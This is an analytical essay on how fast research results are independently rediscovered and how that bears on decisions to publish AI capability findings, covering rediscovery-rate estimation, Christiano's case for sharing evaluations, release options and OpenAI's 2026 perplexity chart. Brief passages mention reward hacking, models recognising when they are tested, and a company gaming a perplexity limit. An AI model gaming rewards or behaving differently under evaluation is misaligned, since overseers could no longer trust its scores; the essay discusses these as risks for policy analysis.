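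Where the wait was short, many groups usually wanted the result, could afford to look for it and had read the same earlier papers. Everyone who used LLaMA for long texts ran into the same limit, and a single person could test a solution. Waits were longer when few people were looking, as with ciphers in the 1970s, and could also be long when people had little reason to look. OpenAI's scaling error went unexplained for 27 months, and then two groups explained it in the same month. High costs matter most when nobody knows whether the result will be worth the money, which seems to have held back GPT-3's rivals.

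To learn how common a short wait is, though, somebody has to count ordinary results as well as famous ones.

### How often a second group turns up

Clancy collected several attempts to do this. The oldest is a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who published it as *Competition in Science* (1974). More than 60% said another scientist had beaten them to a discovery at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. That is compatible with the career figure, because someone with a 2.5% risk per project would have about a 63% chance of being beaten at least once in 40 projects.

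Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and similar molecules, has better records. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to a shared database before publication. The database hides the structure until it is published, usually two to six months later, so two teams that have hidden structures of the same molecule at the same time can't have copied each other. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. A rival released its structure first in 2.9% of projects, and in 8.1% of a smaller set of high-profile ones.

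Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance that a rival would publish first. The average answer was 27%, more than three times the rate in the high-profile set. A researcher who says that someone else is about to publish the same thing may sincerely believe it but greatly overestimate the odds.

*Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues, 2020) identifies technical words that were new to the field and stayed in use. According to Clancy, 5.6% of these words first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. He thinks 2–3% is more realistic, because some authors used a new word in several papers. Even that may be too high, since a shared word is weak evidence of a shared discovery. Five papers introduced "triglyceride" in 2009, and Painter's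 team counted them as five independent innovations, although one was about rats' lungs and another about metabolic disease in Samoans.

Patent studies show how much the estimated rate of simultaneous invention depends on its definition. Until 2013, if two inventors applied for a US patent on the same thing at nearly the same time, the patent office could hold an "interference" to decide who had invented it first. *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers* (Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, 2020) collected 1,329 of these decisions, which Clancy calculates as about 0.02% of successful applications. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) instead searched for applications that examiners had rejected because somebody else had recently filed the same claim, and concluded that 10–11% of patents were in a race, roughly 500 times the interference figure.

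Interferences were rare partly because they typically cost more than $650,000 in lawyers' fees. Two pending applications also qualified only if the inventors filed them within three months of each other. A rejection needed much less overlap, since an examiner could reject some of an application's claims and allow the rest. The founder of GoPro applied for a patent on a wrist-mounted camera harness with 47 claims. The examiner rejected many of them because of a 1982 patent, but the founder still got a patent on 17. Whether he had reinvented the earlier harness depends on which of his claims one considers.

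*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looked for simultaneous discoveries in machine learning among papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations between 2017 and 2025. Filtering reduced 483,809 pairs of papers to 162 candidates, only four of which were on the same topic. The paper concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics.

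That is surprising for a field with so many known twins, but the method would miss many of them. A study of one conference's papers could not have matched kaiokendev's online post with Meta's paper. The result is also a share of pairs, and most pairs of papers at any conference are unrelated, so it isn't the chance that a given paper has a twin.

Automatic searches can also make the opposite mistake of counting papers that aren't independent discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) searched for papers that had nearly the same place in later research, then checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand. Only 34 were independent discoveries. In another 30, the same researchers had published their findings more than once.

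### What a yearly rate implies over twenty years

Clancy used the 2–3% figure to estimate how long the world would wait if the first discoverer gave up. He assumed a project takes a year and the chance of somebody else publishing the idea is the same every year. At 2% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. At 3% it is 54%. If the project takes two years and the 2–3% risk is spread over both, the chance rises to 74–82%.

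| Chance of rediscovery each year | Still unfound after 5 years | Still unfound after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |

On these assumptions, an ordinary idea probably has no second discoverer for two decades. However, Hill and Stein's 2.9% covers only the months when a finished structure is hidden, not a full year. If that period lasts four months, the risk is about 8.5% a year, and only 17% of structures would remain unsolved by anyone else after 20 years. The share remaining would be 31% with a six-month period and only 3% with a two-month period.

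This correction makes rediscovery look much faster, but it may go too far. Hill and Stein counted teams that were finishing at the same time, perhaps because they had all started work in response to a new technique or an earlier paper. Far fewer rivals may remain 15 years later. In the Chrome and Android data on software flaws, most rediscoveries also came within a month of the first report.

Wars give a rare view of what happens when scientists can't read one another's work for years. Clancy describes how the First World War cut researchers off from colleagues on the other side, whose papers they cited 85% less. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year, which suggests that they weren't bound to make the same discoveries. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years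 when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

Clancy points out that the rate is probably much higher for important ideas. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information available before anyone started work on it. More promising proteins drew more teams, and the busiest group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2024) explains this with a model in which projects with the most potential attract the most entrants.

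More groups working on an idea shorten the expected wait, even if none of them is especially likely to succeed. If one group has a 2% chance of finding the idea each year, there is a 67% chance that it remains unfound after 20 years. With ten such groups working separately, that chance falls below 2%. If the overall chance of discovery is 10% a year, Clancy's figure for an important paper, the chance that the idea remains unfound after 20 years is 12%.

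How long a result takes to be found again depends on how important it looks before anyone has it. Researchers could see that faster text generation would be valuable, so several worked on it. Few people look for an idea whose value becomes clear only afterwards, and Clancy thinks such ideas are the most likely to stay undiscovered for a long time. Some capability analysis is of this kind. Checking OpenAI's scaling rule probably looked dull until DeepMind showed how much compute following it wasted.

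### Counting the results that had no twin

The rediscovery rate (λ) is the chance per year that another group finds a result independently. In the simplest model, λ is constant, so a result that no other group has found for three years is as likely to be rediscovered next month as a new one. The chance that no other group has found it after t years is then e^(−λt), and the average rediscovery gap is 1/λ years. If λ is 0.5, the average gap is two years, and the chance that the result has not been rediscovered is 61% after one year and 37% after two.

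For small values, λ is almost the same as the yearly probability in Clancy's calculation. A 10% chance each year corresponds to a λ of 0.105. Unlike a probability, λ can be greater than 1, and a value of 4 means an average wait of three months.

Estimating λ from real cases is harder because publication usually ends the wait. If a group publishes after six months and no twin has appeared, the rediscovery gap was longer than six months, but nobody can tell how much longer. Statisticians call this a censored gap. Merton's view was, in effect, that all solitary discoveries have censored gaps.

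Some evidence suggests that publication prevents duplicate work. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, found that publishing patents reduced the overlap between inventions. Clancy cites another study, which found that the rule requiring the US patent office to disclose most applications after 18 months reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by only 5–15%. Machine learning researchers read new preprints much more closely than inventors read patents, so publication probably prevents a larger share of duplicate work in their field.

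Calculating the typical rediscovery gap from a list of twins gives an estimate that is too short, because the list leaves out results that nobody has rediscovered yet. Engineers would make the same mistake if they tested ten light bulbs for six months, saw three burn out, and estimated how long a bulb lasts by averaging only those three.

The better method is to divide the number of twins by the total time at risk, which is the time during which a twin could have appeared. For each result, this time starts at the first discovery and ends at the second or, if there is no twin, at publication, when the disclosure window closes.

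In an invented example, ten results each go unpublished for six months, and other groups independently find three of them, after one, two and four months. The average gap for these three twins is (1 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3, or about 2.3 months. The seven results without twins add 7 × 6 = 42 months at risk, for a total of 49. The estimate of λ is therefore 3/49 per month, or about 0.73 per year, and the estimated average wait is 49/3, or about 16 months. Averaging only the twins' gaps would underestimate the wait by a factor of seven.

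The average gap between the twins could not have exceeded six months, however hard the results were to find, because nobody could observe a longer one. Even if the true average were a century, the few twins that appeared within six months of each other would be about three months apart on average. The short gaps among machine learning twins therefore partly reflect how soon their authors published.

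The formula gives the value of λ that makes the observations most likely. A twin found at time t contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, and a result still without a twin at time t contributes e^(−λt). For d twins and a total time at risk T, the product of these terms is λ^d e^(−λT), which is largest when λ = d/T.

Because the example has only three twins, the approximate 95% interval for the average gap is wide, from about six months to six and a half years. A single secret result provides even less evidence. OpenAI may have had GPT-3 for seven months before publishing it, and no twin is known from that time. If the average gap were six months, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing no twin, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against Cottier's estimate. OpenAI may also have had the main result behind o1 for about ten months before publishing. If both results had an average gap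 of six months, the chance of no twin in all 17 months would be about 6%. That is better evidence for a longer wait, unless another laboratory had one of the results and kept it secret.

### How the estimate can go wrong

The calculation needs the date when each group had its result, which isn't always obvious. Hill and Stein describe two teams, at the University of California, Irvine, and at Leiden in the Netherlands, that solved the same protein structure. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine but uploaded its finished structure one week after Irvine did. The database then released Leiden's structure nine weeks after Irvine's. A historian with only the release dates would overestimate the gap between the finished structures by eight weeks and would not know that Leiden had collected its data first.

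People can also disagree about whether two results are the same. The management scholar Michaël Bikard, who built a database of 10,927 pairs of twin papers, wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that a discovery "lies in the eyes of the beholder". In the invented example, a strict judge might decide that the result found after four months was too different to count. A more relaxed one might accept two further twins, both found after five months. These choices would move the estimate of the average gap from 16 months to 26 or 9:

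| Version of the example | Twins | Months at risk | Average gap, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 3 | 49 | 16.3 |
| Strict judge rejects the twin at month 4 | 2 | 51 | 25.5 |
| Relaxed judge accepts two more at month 5 | 5 | 47 | 9.4 |
| A silent group had one of the other results at month 3 | 4 | 46 | 11.5 |

The last row allows for groups that find a result, learn that someone has beaten them and never publish. MIT Sloan reports that the losers of patent races are almost three times as likely as the winners to abandon the invention. Structural biologists who lose a race before uploading their work often continue, but they change it. Hill and Stein found that these teams took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already uploaded, and were more likely to add other structures and write about what the protein does. Their papers no longer look like twins of the winner's.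 Both the unpublished results and the altered papers make λ look lower than it is.

Secrecy has the same effect when a company finds a result and decides not to publish it. Even among academics, outsiders often can't tell who is working on what. In *For Money or Glory?*, Hong and Walsh (2008) report that only 13% of experimental biologists in 1998 felt safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work. This secrecy was most closely associated with the fear that a rival would reach the result first.

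But some results that look like independent discoveries are not, and counting them makes the estimate of λ too high. Hong and Walsh describe how news of the physicist Paul Chu's superconductor leaked in the 1980s, although journal reviewers were supposed to keep his papers confidential. The leaked formula listed ytterbium instead of yttrium, and some of the people who followed it accused Chu of planting the error. If the formula had been right, one of them might have published a result that looked like an independent discovery.

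Ganguli and colleagues found a subtler example in a dispute over artificial eye lenses between a team at Allergan and an inventor who had recently consulted there on other projects. The patent office treated them as independent, but employees testified that there were "no secrets" in the research department and that anyone could walk in and out of the building. Across these disputes, the inventors were 1.4 to 4 times as likely to live in the same area as similar inventors who had not made the same thing.

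The method also assumes that the publication date doesn't depend on how close anyone else is to the same result. But researchers who sense a rival tend to hurry. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), teams in the most competitive protein races uploaded their findings two months faster than teams working on lower-priority proteins. If machine learning groups publish soonest when others are about to catch up, publication cuts off the gaps that would have been short, and the estimated wait is too long.

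Results also differ in λ. Suppose half are easy, with an average gap of three months, and half are hard, with an average gap of 20 years. Within a six-month window, other groups would find 86% of the easy results and 2.5% of the hard ones. The formula would give an average gap of about ten months, far too long for the easy results and far too short for the hard ones. We should estimate the gap separately for each group of similar results, such as inexpensive changes to popular models, even though each estimate would rest on fewer cases.

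When results differ like this, the time that has already passed is evidence of how hard a result is. A result picked at random from this mixture is equally likely to be easy or hard, but if a year passes with no twin, the chance that it is hard rises to 98%.

The rate for a single result can also change over time. Speculative decoding may be an example, since two papers appeared within 64 days after about four quiet years. If λ had been 0.1 a year during the long wait and 3 a year once large models became expensive to run, there would have been a 67% chance of no discovery in the first four years and a 47% chance of none in the next three months. A rate estimated from the busy period would be far too high for the quiet one. When the rate changes, the formula uses the sum of λ over the whole period in place of λt, but few records are detailed enough to show when λ rose.

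### Research done by AI systems

AI systems that do research could raise λ by making ideas easier to try. If groups run ten times as many separate searches and each is as likely to succeed as before, λ rises tenfold and the average wait falls from, for example, five years to six months. However, if most groups rely on the same few models, their searches may be so similar that results nobody thinks to look for take as long to find as before.

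The most striking evidence from 2026 is the pair of cryptographic discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. We would expect two such discoveries in such a short time if better models had suddenly raised the rate, but this is a single, famous case, and we have no dates for the discoveries themselves. The overlapping papers on self-distillation that year are even weaker evidence, since groups were already converging on flow matching in 2022.

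The cryptography case also suggests that λ may depend on who has the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI used systems that outsiders could not run. The rate for everyone else might stay low until they get a comparable model and then jump, much as people found chain-of-thought prompting several times within two months of GPT-3's release. The wait would then depend more on how soon another developer catches up than on how hard the problem is.

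AI would shorten the wait less for results that need a lot of computing power. A model might suggest the experiments behind DeepMind's scaling rule in a few minutes, but somebody would still have to train hundreds of models to run them.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* examines conference papers only up to 2025, so it can't show what happened next. A newer count could mislead too, because AI also helps people write up and publish results faster. In the invented example, a result has a 31% chance of gaining a twin during its six months unpublished. If λ doubled and groups published after three months, the chance would still be 31%. Anyone who counted only twins would see no change, although the average gap had fallen from 16 months to eight.

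## Weighing the wait in a decision to publish

Suppose an author has estimated λ for an unpublished result and expects another group to find it in about 16 months. The author can then judge roughly how long withholding the result would make a difference, but not whether it would do good or harm.

In the basic calculation, the author multiplies the speed-up by the harm from each month of it, then weighs that expected harm against what readers gain, such as earlier warning of what AI systems can do, time to prepare defences, and corrections to wrong beliefs.

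The harm per month applies only to the result in question. Giving others a small training improvement 16 months early doesn't bring every AI system forward by 16 months, and for many results the harm per month is close to zero.

The benefits of publishing early also end when somebody else publishes. People who say "it would be discovered anyway" tend to forget this. If another group is going to publish in three weeks, readers will still get the warning then. When everyone would learn the result at the same later date, the length of the wait affects how much the decision matters but not which choice is better. An author who thinks that each month of early access does twice as much harm as good should withhold the result whether the wait is three weeks or three years, although a three-week delay may not be worth the trouble.

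The wait can change the answer when it differs between AI developers and everyone else. Developers may find a result soon and keep it to themselves, while other people go without it for years. Publishing then does more good than harm if:

benefit per month × months gained by other readers > harm per month × months gained by developers

Suppose that without publication, developers would find the result privately after eight months on average, and the public would learn of it after 24 months. Publishing is better if a month of warning does more than a third as much good as a month of early access does harm. If developers would also have waited 24 months, a month of warning would have to do more good than a month of early access does harm.

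An author can therefore make a better case for publishing by arguing that developers will soon have the result but nobody else will. This argument needs evidence that developers are about to find it. In the 2022 dispute over Chinchilla, people assumed that the major laboratories already knew the scaling rule, but at least one apparently did not.

### Christiano's case for sharing measurements

ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested AI systems for dangerous abilities. In 2023, Paul Christiano argued that the group should share its tests, its results, its impressions of what language-model agents did well or badly, and any details of the agents' design that were hard to separate from the results. His claim that ideas like chain-of-thought prompting depend little on any one person was a small part of this argument.

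Christiano thought this information would reduce risk in several ways. Developers who underestimate their own systems spend too little on protecting them, because the case for tight security depends on how much damage a stolen model could do. Governments mostly respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. Even careful developers can fail if, for example, they wrongly believe a model can't tell a test from real use. He guessed that a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

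Christiano expected the harm from acceleration to be much smaller. The people trying hardest to build larger models were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so making more people enthusiastic would add little. They also knew from daily use what the models could do. Written evaluations mainly inform people who don't work with the models, and publishing looks best when that is the case. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm.

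He also argued that early progress is partly offset by slower progress later. If developers make the easy improvements to agents now, those improvements won't be available when investment grows. He guessed that each day gained now would slow progress by half a day later, and was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He thought an extra day of safety research when AI was very powerful would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because researchers could then study the systems that mattered.

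These guesses lead to very different conclusions:

| Time given back for each day gained | Value of a later day | Net effect on useful time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Loses 1 day |
| 0.5 | 2 | Breaks even |
| 0.9 | 2 | Gains 0.8 of a day |
| 0.5 | 1 | Loses half a day |

The later slowdown can't offset every kind of progress equally. Christiano pointed out in a footnote that the average offset must be zero, since speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. An author who relies on this argument needs a reason to think the work has an above-average offset. Christiano thought software generally did and better chips did not.

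One critic disputed the benefit instead, arguing that nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities once they appeared. The critic expected people either to carry on regardless or to realise they were in trouble and have to change course drastically. The critic preferred to set hard limits immediately, but accepted that evaluations could help people choose and enforce them. This is a good objection to sharing measurements that nobody will act on, but it is weaker when someone has already said what they would have to do after a bad result.

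Christiano's calculation has also changed with time. If a day near the arrival of powerful AI is worth twice as much as a day in 2023, then losing a day in late 2026 is a bigger loss than it was in 2023, and less time remains to recover any of it. But he also thought information was most valuable in years when people were likely to be taken by surprise, so the benefit of publishing may have risen too.

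Christiano's confidence in agents has held up less well. He considered them a relatively safe way to build powerful AI because they worked in steps that a person could read and approve. He thought they might become as useful as people before developers saw serious reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Since o1, developers have rewarded models for correct final answers, which is closer to the kind of training he worried about. One reader told him that the value of understanding capabilities was enough to justify sharing evaluations, even for someone unsure whether faster progress on agents was harmless. Christiano agreed that either reason was sufficient. In 2026 an author should rely on the value of understanding.

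### When openness helps rivals or defenders

The harm per month depends heavily on who receives the result. In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that openness about safety methods and goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. He thought openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could be harmful in the long run, because it could bring rivals closer together just as advanced AI arrived. A developer with a year's lead can spend a few months on extra safety tests, but one with a two-week lead may lose its lead by doing so. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, give the example of 20 laboratories all within three months of the leader. Each would feel pressure to cut back on safety, and the least cautious would be more likely to win.

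Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used a mathematical model to examine whether competitors in such a race behave more safely if they know one another's capabilities. Learning that the race is close might tempt a developer to neglect safety, but a developer that doesn't know its competitors' capabilities may do the same because it wrongly believes it is behind.

The answer in their model depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the more capable developer wins. If effort makes little difference to who wins, nobody gains much by taking risks, and the race is safe whatever the developers know. A moderately decisive race is most dangerous when each developer knows only its own capabilities. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is the most dangerous condition only when the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu and his co-authors caution against relying too much on any one model, including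 theirs. Their model also covers only knowledge of how capable the competitors are, whereas a paper that teaches rivals a better training method changes their capabilities as well.

In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They first considered whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, which is the rediscovery question. They also considered whether attackers could understand and apply it, and whether defenders could use it to find an effective solution that people would adopt. They warned AI researchers against simply copying the disclosure practices of computer security because, for example, no software update can stop people from being fooled by convincing fake text.

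The last part of their test often matters most for capability analysis. A paper showing that models can recognise when someone is testing them gives evaluators a problem to fix. A paper explaining why one training method beats another may give them nothing new to do, although it could help them forecast.

### How the argument affects its own truth

A public result requires someone to find it and then publish it. Suppose five other laboratories are each capable of finding a result, at a rate of 0.147 a year. Their combined rate is 0.735, so one of them will find it after about 16 months on average. The average wait for a publication may be much longer:

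| Laboratories that would publish | Average wait for a private rediscovery | Average wait for a publication |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 16 months | 16 months |
| 4 of 5 | 16 months | 20 months |
| 3 of 5 | 16 months | 27 months |
| 2 of 5 | 16 months | 3.4 years |
| 1 of 5 | 16 months | 6.8 years |

Suppose the author's laboratory and the other five all withhold a harmful result only if doing so will keep it from the public for at least two years on average. A laboratory that expects all the others to publish estimates a delay of 16 months, so it publishes. One that expects no more than three of them to publish estimates a delay of at least 27 months, so it withholds. If all six laboratories share either expectation, their decisions will confirm it. The claim that "someone else will publish" is therefore partly a prediction about how many others accept the same argument.

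A single researcher can do little about this and should estimate the wait from what laboratories actually do. A large laboratory or a major conference has more influence and can't treat the field's habits as fixed, because a change in its policy may change what others expect.

However, a result stops being secret as soon as one laboratory publishes it. Suppose five laboratories have a result that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, and that person is more likely than the others to have misjudged the action.

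They suggested that people in this position should give weight to what the others think. If the five laboratories published only when at least three of them agreed, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall from 67% to about 6%. But if any one of them could veto publication, a safe result would be blocked 67% of the time, assuming each had a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous.

Christiano accepted that small groups shouldn't act against most people's estimate of the risk, but he believed a majority of AI safety researchers favoured sharing evaluations. It is harder to find out what others think about a particular unpublished result. A laboratory can't ask its rivals whether to publish a method without telling them it has one, and it usually doesn't know which of them have already found it.

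Frequent rediscovery makes the unilateralist's curse worse, since more groups will have the result and any of them can release it. Each author therefore has less reason to expect a result to stay secret. The groups also have more reason to agree on a policy before they find the next result.

### Four forms of release

An author doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and staying silent. Wasil and colleagues describe many intermediate choices, including who receives a finding, which parts they get and when. Most combine a few basic forms:

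| Form | What rival developers get | What other readers get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The result and the method | The same, with the best chance to check it | Nobody can take it back |
| Results without the method | A hint | A warning that they may be unable to check | The hint can shorten the search for the method |
| Delay | Nothing until the release, unless someone else publishes first | The same | The warning comes late too |
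| Private disclosure | Nothing, if no one leaks it | Selected people can prepare | Everyone else remains uninformed |

Full release makes the most sense when readers need the details. Researchers could correct DeepMind's fitted formula only because its paper included enough information for them to reconstruct the data. A result that nobody outside the lab can check may mislead people about AI risk as easily as it informs them.

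Releasing results without the method is less safe than it often seems, because even a hint can help a well-equipped rival a great deal, as o1 showed. Suppose news of a result would raise the combined rate at which other groups find the method from 0.735 to 2 a year. Announcing the result alone would then cut the average wait for the method by ten months, from 16 to six. Releasing only the results works better when the method is obvious, because the news then adds little, or when rivals wouldn't know what to try even after hearing that something had worked.

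ARC Evals took a version of this approach in 2023. It published a description of its work on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts, the details of the agents and most of its discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought the group should eventually share much more.

A delay gains less time than its length suggests, because someone else may publish first. If λ is 0.735 and every rediscoverer publishes at once, the chance of being overtaken during a six-month delay is 1 − e^(−0.735 × 0.5), or 31%. The expected time gained is that chance divided by λ, which is 0.42 years, or about five months. Longer delays gain progressively less for each month of silence:

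| Length of delay | Chance that another group publishes first | Expected delay for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17% | 2.7 months |
| 6 months | 31% | 5.0 months |
| 12 months | 52% | 8.5 months |
| 24 months | 77% | 12.6 months |
| Indefinite | 100% eventually | 16.3 months |

An author who is very unsure of λ can still estimate fairly precisely how much time a short delay will gain. The ten invented results used earlier to estimate the rate were compatible with an average gap of six to 78 months. Across that range, the average gain from a six-month delay rises only from 3.8 to 5.8 months, while the average gain from withholding the result indefinitely rises from six months to 78. Hardly anyone can estimate λ well, and this matters much more for a decision about permanent secrecy than for one about a six-month delay.

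Wasil and colleagues add that an author can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish. This favours a delay when the author expects to learn something, such as whether a rival is close to the same result or whether a test for the dangerous ability will be ready by spring. If nothing will change during the delay, waiting only postpones the same harms and benefits.

Private disclosure can warn people about a dangerous ability with less risk of speeding up its development than other forms of disclosure. An author can tell evaluators or government officials about the ability while rivals continue to search for it unaided. The risk of a leak grows with each person told. If an author tells 20 people and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking the result within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. Some of the best-qualified readers also work for AI developers, and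 they can't forget the result when they return to their other projects.

Academic credit gives authors another reason to publish early, since a rival who publishes first usually gets most of it. Wasil and colleagues recommend storing findings in private repositories that record the date. An author could then prove priority years later without having published the method. They also recommend that laboratories set up review boards, with members from their safety and security teams, to consider catastrophic risks before a release. Such a board can correct a researcher's optimism about one paper, but it does little about the unilateralist's curse because it works for a single laboratory.

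### What laboratories do

The leading laboratories began moving away from open publication well before 2025. According to Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities work because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind suggested in an interview with *Time* that the industry might have to stop publishing its findings openly.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers needed more people's approval to publish. The newspaper described this mainly as a way to protect the company's competitive position. A laboratory's motive affects which papers it holds back. A company worried about competition will delay a useful training method, but it may also delay a paper that makes its product look bad, even if that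 paper would help people working on safety.

Such embargoes affect everyone else's decision about when to publish. If all five laboratories in the earlier example published six months after finding a result, the average wait for a publication would rise from 16 months to 22. An author who held a result back for six months could then be beaten to publication only by a laboratory that had found it earlier.

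Other developers publish methods, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did with their reasoning models. For results they can afford to reproduce, it may be reasonable to assume that two of five laboratories are willing to publish, which gives an average wait of 3.4 years at the rates assumed above. There may be no willing publisher for work that needs the largest computers.

Laboratories routinely measure the prediction error of their models after the first stage of training, but by late 2026 they were unusually reluctant to share it. Jared Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that they rarely disclosed such data. He was explaining why Anthropic had decided to publish its own figures, 12 days after OpenAI did so.

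### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction error of its models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own collection. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

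The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

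Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plotted OpenAI's 13 models by date and fitted two straight lines. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded OpenAI's newest internal model.

This is capability analysis of the kind Christiano wanted to see, and OpenAI released the results without the methods. Raschka said he would still love to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that chart, a rival can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better techniques.

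No other group could have measured OpenAI's unreleased models on OpenAI's private code, so nobody else would have published this chart. But the useful fact behind it was that the first stage of training could still improve quickly, and rivals could discover that by training their own models. Anthropic published its own curve within two weeks, so it already had the measurements. It learned from the chart where OpenAI stood, but it didn't need the chart to see how its own models were improving.

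Even OpenAI's acceleration may not have been much of a surprise. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argued that public information largely explained it. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up and then used computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw offered this as the default explanation and did not claim to be certain of it. If it is right, rivals learned little from the chart, but the chart was also less of a warning to everyone else, because catching up is a one-off gain.

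People outside the laboratories could still use the figures in ways they couldn't use rumours. OpenAI expects the next large change in capabilities when the error reaches 0.70. Falling to that level from 0.76 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A government deciding how soon to prepare would want to know which estimate was closer to the truth.

The warning is less useful if the acceleration isn't real. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. The post doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted to using a small test set. It was also unclear whether OpenAI had corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which can alter the score. Progress was also uneven during the slow period.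 The score fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at METR's fitted rate, but GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 almost three years later.

GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a clearer example. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction error, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o only 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Someone who had tracked only prediction error from 2023 to 2025 would have missed most of the progress.

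Much of the benefit Pachocki hoped for depends on what developers do next. He proposed that they agree on limits and commit not to train models past each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His proposal at least answers the complaint that nobody has planned how to react to a measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought that limits on prediction error would be good but other ways to slow development would be better. A company could manipulate the score, for example by training a capable model never to use the letter Z, which would make its measured error infinite. Detecting subtler tricks would require expert auditors.

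They also worried that while companies waited at the limit, researchers would keep finding better training methods that they weren't allowed to use at full scale. Someone could leak or steal these methods, or a company could abandon the limit and apply them all at once. According to Lorica, Anthropic raised a similar concern and added that a limit would give laboratories a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

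Putting numbers on the decision shows how much of it is guesswork. Suppose the chart persuaded at least one laboratory to invest in this stage of training and brought dangerous systems forward by two weeks, while an agreement on limits would delay them by six months. Ignoring every other benefit, publishing is the better choice if it raises the chance of an agreement by more than about 8 percentage points. That threshold would be less than 2 points if the chart brought dangerous systems forward by only three days, and 33 points if it brought them forward by two months.

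| Input | Evidence available | What would count against publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up for rivals | Anthropic already had its own curve; OpenAI gave no method or compute | A laboratory that spent much more on this stage of training because of the chart |
| Wait for other readers | Laboratories rarely share these figures | Good estimates of the acceleration from public information alone |
| Accuracy of the chart | Small test set, 13 models, possible tokenizer change | An artefact behind most of the sudden fall |
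| Increase in the chance of agreed limits | Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures | Laboratories that exchange figures but never accept a limit |
| Decisiveness of the race | No direct measurement | A race in which a small lead settles who wins |

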